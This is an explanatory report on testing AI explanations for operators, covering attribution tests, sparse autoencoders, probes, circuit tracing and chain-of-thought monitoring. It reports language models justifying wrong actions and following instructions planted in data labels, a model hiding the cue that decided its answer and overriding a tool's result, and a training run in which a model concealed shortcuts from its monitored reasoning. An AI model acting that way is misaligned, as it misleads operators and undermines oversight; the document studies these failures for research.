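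Tests also tend to include too many AI errors. A third of the recommendations in the sepsis experiment were unsafe, and the AI was wrong about six of the 20 drone alerts. People who have just seen bad advice are likely to be on guard, whereas an operator in service might see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. At a realistic error rate of 1%, a test would need 100 recommendations per operator to include a single error. A reasonable compromise is to give many operators a run of good advice followed by one plausible mistake. This measures overreliance more realistically, but each operator contributes only one decision.

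Finally, operators may treat a new tool differently from one they have used for months. The engineer in the grid evaluation felt he hadn't seen enough of the tool to judge its reliability. He also became faster in later trials, which he put down to getting to know the simulated grid. Operators should therefore practise with the tool before the test, on cases that include some of its mistakes, and repeat the test with new cases after several weeks of use. If they catch fewer errors the second time, the first test overestimated how well they catch mistakes in regular use.

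## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

A test with planted mistakes can show whether an explanation helps operators, but not whether it is true, as the hypothetical system that highlighted random words illustrates. A true explanation can also be useless. At the pulp mill, past values of Kappa probably affected the forecast of Kappa, but operators couldn't use that fact.

Researchers often credit the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations to Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper, although Jacovi and Goldberg trace the word "faithful" to a paper from 1985. Their main contribution was a set of rules for testing faithfulness. Under these rules, testers shouldn't rely on people's opinions of an explanation. They also shouldn't compare it with the right answer, because a model's wrong answers need faithful explanations too.

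A medical heat map that falls on a tumour highlights what a radiologist would want the model to use, but the model may have used something else. Developers can even train a model so that its heat maps overlap better with tumours. Akter et al. (2026) warn in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that better overlap doesn't establish that the model relies more on the tumour. Testing whether it does requires experiments on the model.

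### Removing the inputs that the explanation names

If an explanation names certain inputs as important, the obvious test is to take them away:

1. Run the model on the case and record its score.
2. Replace the named inputs with neutral values, such as calm weather for high wind, and run the model again. If the score drops a lot, the model needed those inputs. Researchers call this drop comprehensiveness.
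3. Put the named inputs back, neutralise all the others, and run the model once more. If the score hardly drops, the named inputs were enough. Researchers call this drop sufficiency, so a low sufficiency score is, confusingly, a good one.

The power line has an overload score of 80 with both high wind and an outage. The score is 30 with the wind alone, 20 with the outage alone and 10 with neither. For the score of 80, the display might read "High wind caused this".

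| Explanation | Drop without the named causes | Drop with only the named causes |
|---|---|---|
| High wind | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Outage | 80 − 30 = 50 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| High wind and outage | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 − 80 = 0 |

A developer who stopped after step 2 would see the score fall by 60 points without the wind and might approve the explanation. Step 3 shows that the explanation is incomplete, because wind alone produces a score of only 30. The explanation leaves out the outage, which was just as necessary for the overload and is the only cause the operator can act on.

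The two measures can also contradict each other. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either of two sensors on a transformer reads hot, and today both do. An explanation that names only the left sensor fails step 2, since the alarm continues without that sensor, but it passes step 3 perfectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and concludes that testers have to decide what an explanation should establish before choosing a measure. An operator who reads "High wind caused this" will probably assume that nothing else was needed, so this explanation should have to pass both steps.

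Choosing the neutral value is difficult because the replacement can create an unrealistic input. If a tester blacks out part of a chest X-ray, the score may drop simply because the model has never processed an image like it. On a grid, setting the wind to zero while the wind farms still report full output creates a situation that can't occur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. A developer could therefore try several measures and replacement values and report the most flattering result, so buyers should ask for the test to be fixed in advance.

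### Scrambling the model

If a heat map describes what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using neural networks that classify images. They randomized the weights in stages, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and produced a new heat map at each stage.

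Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should. But the maps from Guided Backprop, another popular method, stayed almost the same even after the whole network was randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, a method like this could neatly outline the heart whatever the model had learned.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise each image's label. Guided Backprop still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the pictures.

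Judging these results by eye isn't safe. For some methods, the bird in a photograph remained visible in the heat map after the researchers had scrambled several of the model's layers, even though the numbers behind the map had changed a great deal. Parts of the image that had counted in favour of the answer could now count against it.

A method's result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with specially designed tasks, such as pictures in which only one of several objects determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. Passing also proves very little. A program that turned the network's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass, because the dots would change with the weights.

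Still, the test quickly exposes explanations that have no connection to the model. The written reasons in the dermatology experiment would fail it, because GPT-4V would have written the same kind of text for the same diagnosis regardless of what was inside the diagnostic model.

An even quicker check is to request the heat map for a different answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, so the map for "husky" can't explain why the model gave that answer.

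### Predicting the model's answer on altered cases

A faithful explanation should let a person predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. In the overload example, a tester could give an operator the explanation "High wind caused this" and ask what the score would be with the neighbouring line restored. The operator would probably guess it would stay near 80, but the model's score is 30. With the explanation "High wind while the neighbouring line is out", the operator would at least expect a large drop.

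However, operators can often predict the model's answer from their own knowledge. A cardiologist who sees an enlarged heart may expect the model to answer "heart failure" regardless of the explanation. The test therefore needs a comparison group that predicts the model's answers without seeing the explanations.

A false explanation can predict the model's answers well on its ordinary data, so testers also need altered cases. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In the data, both are correlated with race, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's answers even though the model never uses race. Changing only the person's race would reveal the error, because the rule would predict a different answer while the model's answer stayed the same.

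Recruiting people for such tests is expensive, so Selbæk and Hammer (2026) automated a version of the idea in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. Their software takes each input's effect on the output from the explanation, adds up the effects, and checks how closely the total matches the model's output on new data. But simple addition misses the effects that inputs have in combination. In the overload example, adding 20 for the wind and 10 for the outage to the starting score of 10 gives 40, half the true score.

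Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations to test whether common quality measures could detect the damage. Measures that reward simple explanations rated the damaged versions higher than the originals. Another measure, which compares the changes predicted by the explanation's scores with the changes in the model's output, failed to detect that the researchers had shuffled the explanation. A high quality score from one of these measures therefore gives little reassurance.

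### Comparing explanation methods

Developers can also run two attribution methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured agreement partly by the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If each method lists five inputs and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 60%. Other measures accounted for the order of the inputs and whether each one raised or lowered the score.

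Six explanation methods often disagreed when tested on four sets of real data. In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they often ran into such disagreement. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that the respondent didn't know.

If two explanation methods disagree about which input mattered most, an operator shouldn't treat either answer as settled. But the methods may be measuring different things. For example, one may measure the effect of a tiny change in the wind and the other the effect of having no wind at all. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model, since both can share the same flaw.

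Some disagreement comes from the models rather than the methods. Wind speed and wind-farm output rise and fall together, so one overload model may rely on wind speed and an equally accurate one on output. A routine update could then change the top reason on an operator's screen even though the grid had not changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, with correlated inputs like these, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging the scores over many models makes them more stable, but the developer then has to give up ranking the correlated inputs against each other. Showing "wind" as a single reason would be a sensible way to do this.

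### What feature scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a more fundamental limit on methods with two properties that sound desirable. The first is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a starting point. The second is that when two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two models. Shapley values have both properties.

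For example, on a day without an outage, two models of a power line might both give an overload score of 10 in calm weather and 30 in today's wind of 90 kilometres an hour. In the first model, the score rises steadily with the wind. In the second, it rises to 50 at 80 kilometres an hour, then falls to 30 as turbines shut down to prevent damage. An explanation that compares today with calm weather attributes 20 points to the wind in both models. But if the wind eases slightly, the overload score falls in the first model and rises in the second. An operator who saw only the 20 points could not tell which would happen.

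Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a person who uses the scores to predict how a model would respond to a change may do no better than chance. Their proof covers any sufficiently flexible type of model, including ordinary neural networks.

Despite the theorem, feature scores are a reliable guide in a linear model, where each unit of wind always adds the same amount. For very small changes, developers can use the gradient, which measures exactly how the output responds near the present case. They can also run the model again with the wind at 80, 70 and 60 kilometres an hour and show the operator the results, which are often easier to interpret than a score. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values don't add up to the model's output, but that doesn't show that Grad-CAM is reliable.

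Another approach is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple models, and that scores for groups can succeed. In the overload example, the combined effect of wind and outage would get its own score of 40, whereas Shapley values split it between the two.

### Language models explaining a grid agent

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, September 2026) tested explanations in words for a software agent that estimates German electricity demand every hour and then raises, lowers or maintains generation. The agent ran on data from 2019 and 2020, not on a live grid.

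Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, each had to explain the agent's actions in one sentence. They received the latest demand reading, the agent's estimates before and after that reading, the forecast and the chosen action. They didn't receive the scores by which the agent had ranked its possible actions, so they had to infer the reason for its choice. The researchers provoked three kinds of failure:

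| Failure | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing false data | Demand readings off by 600 megawatts for ten hours | None of 30 explanations raised a doubt |
| Defending a wrong action | 20 cases per model in which the agent acted in the wrong direction | GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus justified 16 of 20, Gemini 19 of 20 |
| Following planted text | Instructions hidden in the label that names the source of a reading | All three models revealed information from their prompts; results for other attacks varied |

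The false readings pushed the agent's estimate off by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The explanations described this estimate correctly, so they were faithful to the agent's data but wrong about the grid. It is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the language models, because the agent's estimates were normally off by about 400 megawatts and Raval and colleagues didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the false readings.

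An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's next-best action was in the opposite direction. In one case, demand was 49,840 megawatts, the forecast was 50,210, and the agent cut generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent was "anticipating a softer next-hour load". An operator with the forecast on screen could have seen that demand was expected to rise.

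The 80–95% rate for defending wrong actions probably overstates the problem. The researchers asked the language model why the agent chose the action and told it to focus on practical implications, "not the math", which encourages it to justify the action. The cases came from about eight days of data, and the researchers didn't record exactly how they selected them. The evidence on planted text is weaker still, because the paper doesn't report how many times the researchers tried each attack, and its table and chart don't match on some results.

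Raval and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test the explanations on operators, so nobody knows whether operators would have been misled. They suggest a small study in which about ten people try to pick out the faulty explanations. They also propose several remedies, including a second source of demand data and a prompt that asks whether the action was justified, but they tested none of them. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are old models, and newer ones may detect more contradictions. But even a better language model couldn't report how the agent ranked its actions without access to that ranking.

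### True of the model, misleading about the world

A feature score can pass a removal test and still mislead an operator. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so an accurate model must compare a patient's blood pressure with what is normal for their age. Removing age makes the model less accurate, which confirms that the model uses it. But a clinician who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease.

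Statisticians call an input like age in this example a suppressor variable. It helps the model filter out irrelevant variation in another input. An expert who doesn't know this might also reject a good model because it appears to rely on something irrelevant.

Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about explanations that show how to change a model's output. If a model detects a disease partly from a symptom, treating the symptom may lower the predicted risk without affecting the disease. The explanation would be correct about the model but would mislead a clinician who used it to choose a treatment. To avoid this, developers need to know how the inputs relate to each other and to the disease, which experiments on the model alone cannot establish.

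### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanations don't match. She recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a simple points system.

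People who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. But being able to see the inputs isn't always enough, as the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover showed.

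Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful quantities, such as laboratory results or equipment records. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

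Later evidence mostly suggests that readable models sacrifice little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison on 16 drug research tasks, in which readable models did slightly worse, and a public policy study that found no general trade-off between readability and accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that many different models often fit noisy data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. It recommends readable models by default where they have already performed well on similar problems.

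That condition matters because even a modest loss of accuracy can lead to deaths. *Stop comparing spells* imagines two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five understandable measurements and catches 75% of arrests, while the other combines hundreds of variables and catches 85%, so the readable model would miss ten more of every 100 arrests. The article argues that such gaps often exist because developers haven't put enough work into the readable version. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the opposing view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can read it. If the gap remains after a serious attempt to close it, and the more accurate model raises no more false alarms, it seems the better choice. Staff would then have to rely on its tested performance rather than on understanding it.

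Readable models can also be harder to interpret than they look. In a decision tree, a person follows a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer. An operator might follow the branches for high wind, high demand and an outage, and report all three as reasons, even if the tree would have given the same answer with normal demand. *No silver bullet* shows that reasons read off in this way can contain many unnecessary conditions, which software can quickly remove for decision trees and lists of rules. Haufe and colleagues add that a simple model can contain suppressor variables, just as a neural network can.

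Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting a developer's claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Some language-processing models assign each word a weight, called an attention weight, and researchers used to treat these weights as a built-in explanation. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights showed which words the model had relied on. A model that comes with its own explanation therefore needs the same tests as any other.

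### Reasons from a planner's own limits and costs

Some systems choose an action by comparing options against explicit limits or costs. The software can record which limit ruled out each option, for example that turning aircraft B would bring it within four miles of a third aircraft. Because it records this during the decision, it doesn't have to reconstruct a reason afterwards. The ship-avoidance system that Jose and colleagues tested works in a similar way.

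Even a correct record can lead to a wrong conclusion. In the earlier example with two ships, the planner gave turning right a penalty of 25 points and turning left a penalty of 57, including 30 for breaking a rule. The explanation named the rule, so an officer might infer that the system would turn left if the rule didn't apply. But turning left would then have a penalty of 27, so the system would still turn right. Developers can catch this by deleting the named penalty or limit and running the planner again. If the choice stays the same, the explanation should mention the other reason, which in this case is a slightly higher risk of collision on the left.

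A similar problem arises if several limits rule out the same option and the software records only the first one it checks. A controller who works around that limit will find the option still blocked.

The record also covers only the part of the system that uses explicit limits. If a neural network first selects ten options for the planner to compare, the record can't show why the network left out an eleventh. If a language model turns the record into sentences, it may add reasons that the planner never used. Filling the recorded numbers into fixed sentences is safer, though the result is duller to read.

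### Simulated consequences

Operators can judge a GridOptions strategy without knowing why the AI proposed it. The displayed line loads come from a grid simulation and don't describe the AI's reasoning. Scrambling the AI's search would change which strategies appear, but not the predicted loads for a given strategy. The relevant test compares the predicted loads with the measured ones after an operator carries out the strategy.

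For a single switching decision, an operator usually needs only this, provided the simulation covers everything important. A faithful account of how the AI searched might be interesting, but a strategy that overloads a line is bad even if the AI reached it sensibly.

A simulation can't catch a mistake in data it shares with the AI, such as the plant output missing from TenneT's forecast or the false demand readings in Raval and colleagues' study. A faithful explanation of the AI wouldn't help either, because the AI could be using the data normally. The operator needs a second source of data, such as live measurements from the lines.

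Operators may also want to know which strategies the AI failed to propose and in which situations it tends to do badly. They can't learn either by simulating the strategies on the screen. A faithful explanation might help, but operators would have to piece the answer together from many separate decisions during their normal work. It is more practical for developers to look for these weaknesses beforehand and teach operators what they find.

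Clinicians have a greater need for faithful explanations because they can't check a diagnosis by simulation. If a patient needs treatment now and the blood test that would confirm or rule out the diagnosis takes an hour, it matters whether the model relied on fluid in the lungs or on marks left by a portable scanner.

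## What interpretability research offers an operator

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model relied on by examining what happens inside it. Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers try to read these activations. Most of the tools were built for language models, but some researchers have also applied them to medical models.

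### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. The approximation is h ≈ b + Dz, where h is the activation, b is a fixed starting point, each column of D is a feature, and z gives the strength of each feature. The autoencoder is trained to keep the error small while leaving nearly all of z at zero. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a dictionary of about 16,000 features on a medical model, and only about 77 were active for each token (a word or word fragment).

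The features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this is the slowest and least reliable stage, because a label can predict when a feature is active and still describe only something that tends to occur alongside the feature.

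*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on medical text. One feature was labelled "Lapse Feature", and this label predicted the feature's activity with a score of 0.97 out of 1. The feature was active for both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. A cardiologist would see little in common between these conditions, and the feature may just be tracking a string of letters.

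Five medical experts tested labels like these for *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a model that searches medical texts. They read a feature's description and a passage, then judged whether the passage would activate the feature. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three, the feature was active when they expected it not to be. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so other features may be harder to predict. The experts also made no clinical decisions, so the test doesn't show whether the labels would help a doctor.

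*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, warns that a feature can be easy to label, or useful for some task, without being part of how the model reaches its answer. Such a feature does not faithfully explain the answer. One study cited in the review found that, in several settings, features from a model with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from a trained model, so a buyer in those settings could not tell the two models apart from the scores alone.

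An inactive feature can also mislead, because a specialised feature sometimes activates in place of a broader one. Suppose an X-ray model has a feature labelled "portable scanner" and another that responds to one manufacturer's portable scanners. For an image from one of that manufacturer's portable scanners, the first feature might be at zero, and a clinician who saw this would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected a portable scanner.

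### Probes

If developers already know what they are looking for, they can use a simpler tool called a probe. They collect activations from cases where they know the answer to a question, such as whether a portable scanner took the X-ray, and train a small model to predict the answer from the activations. The probe typically multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it takes almost no time to run.

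A probe can show that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. For example, an X-ray model may encode the type of scanner without using it to make a diagnosis. To find out, developers have to change the activations and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Even when editing an activation changes a model's answer, the result may not show how the model normally produces its answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which such an edit changed the answer only by opening a route through the network that the model hadn't been using. Similarly, closing a switch to a spare power line sends power along it, but this doesn't prove that the town normally gets its power that way.

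Probes may be more useful for identifying answers likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that a simple probe could predict whether a language model's answer was correct, while the confidence the model expressed in writing was almost uninformative. An operator could see the probe's result as a warning light, without needing to understand activations.

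But a probe that flags possible errors is only useful if most of its warnings are worth checking. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and a probe flags nine of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The operator would see about 59 warnings, about 50 of them false alarms. The UK controllers who weeded out false conflict warnings faced a similar problem.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

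Features and probes describe one internal state at a time. Circuit tracing tries to show how one state leads to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a well-known example from 2025, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The analysis went roughly like this:

1. The researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the original but computes with readable features.
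2. They ran the question through it and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and contributions as arrows.
3. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active on the way to the answer, "Austin".
4. To test this, they replaced the Texas feature with one for California in the original model. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

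The fourth step matters most because it tests the explanation on the original model. A graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. The explanation could have failed this test, since swapping the Texas feature should have made no difference if the feature had played no part in the original.

Most graphs are much harder to read than this one. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured just a fraction of the model's computation. A controller with three minutes could not wait for someone to interpret such a graph.

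*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since automated the grouping and description of features, and recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had previously analysed by hand. Calculating the graph can still be slow. For two image generators, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports averages of 23 and 46 minutes per graph on a single high-end processor. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced a small language model as it wrote software, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters (about a short paragraph), and a patient's notes are usually far longer than that.

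The graphs also leave a lot out. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, simplified graphs for questions about capital cities scored 0.53 on a measure of the share of the question's influence on the answer that passes through identified features. The rest passes through parts that the graph doesn't explain. A more lenient measure gave 0.83. *DifFRACT* checked its graphs by switching off features in the original image generators, one at a time. The effects matched the graphs' ranking of features by importance only moderately well, with typical correlations of 0.57 and 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

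### Describing internal states in words

Other tools produce sentences instead of diagrams. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received. It then tested them on harder tasks, such as recovering a secret word that a model had learned to hide.

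Training on known answers limits what an oracle can learn, because developers rarely know what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

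Accuracy is the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The three Claude models in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation. The texts also covered only one layer of each model.

A text can help reconstruct an activation without describing it correctly, just as "the man in the red jumper" can identify a patient in a waiting room without revealing anything about his illness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this objection, and some evidence supports it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from a similar system, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying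 the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the texts contain many false claims. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one text quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can use these patterns to decide what to investigate, but an operator would probably read the text as a statement of fact.

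Some descriptions passed a harder test. The researchers edited the description of the rhyme to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's internal state. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. The description was evidently connected to what the model wrote next, but a success rate of one half leaves much unexplained.

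Missing information is harder to notice than false information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so they may fail to mention something present in the activation. An operator who asked an oracle whether the model had registered the portable scanner could not safely rely on a "no".

### Is written reasoning faithful?

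Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The chain of thought is the most tempting explanation to show operators because it is already in words and requires no extra tools.

A model's written reasoning contains useful information. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that a second model could catch a model taking shortcuts in programming tasks far more effectively by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. This worked even when the second model was the weaker of the two.

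A model's stated reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number, so the formula made the difference.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different result. An attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied more on that than on the tool. The answer was right, but a grid operator would want to know if an assistant had replaced a measured line load with its own estimate.

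Some researchers are trying to detect such omissions automatically. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected parts of the reasoning and looks for discrepancies with the text. A discrepancy is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the text is false, since a circuit is also only an approximation.

Future models may write down less of what they compute. In September 2026, *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* relayed a news report that OpenAI was using a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model can repeat internal steps before it writes the next word. The report warned that this could make written reasoning less faithful, but it had not yet been a problem in practice.

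Written reasoning is most useful to an operator when it mentions a problem. If an assistant writes that the weather data are six hours old, for example, the operator can check the time of the report. But there may be a problem even when the reasoning doesn't mention one.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

A training accident at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can become less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

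Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The 61% refers to how often terms related to shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

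In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

The same thing could happen to explanations that developers train to please operators. Suppose a hospital's AI writes a reason for each diagnosis, and the developer rewards the reasons that doctors rate highly. Doctors would give a low rating to "The image came from a portable scanner, which suggests a very sick patient". The model could then get a better rating either by no longer relying on the scanner, as the developer hopes, or by still relying on it but writing about fluid in the lungs instead. In the second case, the ratings would go up, but the doctors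 would lose their only warning that the model relies on the scanner.

Google cites the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer of explanations for operators could similarly train the model on whether its diagnoses are right, without using doctors' ratings to train its reasoning. Ratings can safely influence the layout and length of the display, as long as someone checks that the shorter version keeps the inconvenient facts.

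### Finding spurious cues from the inside

The clearest example of these tools exposing a spurious cue comes from a general-purpose language model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" in the question to "champagne", so the switch didn't depend on the word a reader might have blamed. The descriptions of the model's internal states had mentioned Russian well before that word appeared.

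This pattern led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated a question into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look for subtle signs of a user's "real" language. The descriptions only suggested where to look, and the training data confirmed the suspicion. Developers could then correct the fault at its source, which users could not do themselves.

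Medical evidence is less direct. *PSF-Med* examined why medical models that process images and text sometimes change their answer when a user rewords the question. In preliminary experiments, the internal states at one layer of a model called MedGemma best predicted which answers would flip. In principle, these states could be used to warn a clinician that an answer is unstable, but the clinician can get much the same warning by asking the question twice in different words.

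No one has yet properly tested whether a medical model's features help clinicians make decisions. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, and found the resulting features easier to interpret than the model's own. This finding was based on correlations, related statistics and names generated by another model. Five experts also predicted when features would be active, which was closer to a test with practitioners. A convincing trial would have clinicians diagnose patients with and without the features, and include some cases in which the model relied on the wrong thing.

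### How the tools compare with an operator's needs

The last row of this table describes a controller who has three minutes to decide on a recommended turn.

| Tool | Question it answers | Intended reader | Time required | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active inside the model? | Researchers and developers | Quick to run after training, but slow to label | Labels can be wrong, and an inactive feature doesn't mean the concept is absent |
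| Probe | Does the internal state contain this one property? | Developers, or operators if it triggers a warning | Almost none after training | The model may not use the property; false alarms |
| Attribution graph | Which features contributed to this output? | Researchers | Often minutes to calculate and up to hours to interpret | Describes a replacement model and omits part of the computation |
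| Description in words | What might this internal state represent? | Auditors and developers | Hundreds of tokens of text for each activation | Invented details and blind spots |
| Written reasoning | What did the model write before answering? | Developers and monitoring software | Seconds to minutes to read | Can omit what decided the answer |
| **What the controller needs** | Which aircraft is this about, and how far apart will they pass? | The controller | About 18 seconds to read | Someone has to measure it before the tool goes into service |

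Only a probe runs comfortably within the controller's deadline. But the controller is asking about the traffic, and all of the tools, including the probe, describe the model, so producing graphs faster would not help answer the question.

The tools are better suited to the controllers' question about why the AI had treated two similar conflicts differently. A specialist would have time to trace both cases after the shift, but would still have to explain the result in terms the controller understands.

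### Explanations for operators or faults found beforehand?

Some researchers expect this work to lead to explanations that operators can use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) argues that doctors have to justify their decisions, detect failures and document their reasoning, which is difficult if nobody can see inside the model. It presents features that people can describe in words as a step towards medical AI "aligned with human language". Renzulli and colleagues see their features as a step towards clinically reliable models.

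The best argument for this position is that simulations and outside text generators can't show what a diagnosis was based on. A display based on internal features could, in principle, show a clinician that a diagnosis depends mainly on signs of a portable scanner. The work is also taking less time as software takes over more of the labelling and analysis, so the hours that circuit tracing took in 2025 are not a permanent limit.

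Before a clinician could rely on that sentence, someone would also have to establish that the label is right, that the feature influenced this particular diagnosis, and that nothing equally important is missing. Developers can test this over many past cases, but the next patient may differ from those cases. Clinicians might also ignore the sentence or misunderstand it, as most seem to have done with the heat maps from biased models.

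Others see the main value in finding faults before a model goes into service. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their method is especially suited to auditing, where it can suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method takes too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript, and that the company tries to confirm its findings independently before fully trusting them. Unlike an auditor with several days, an operator in the middle of a decision can't do that.

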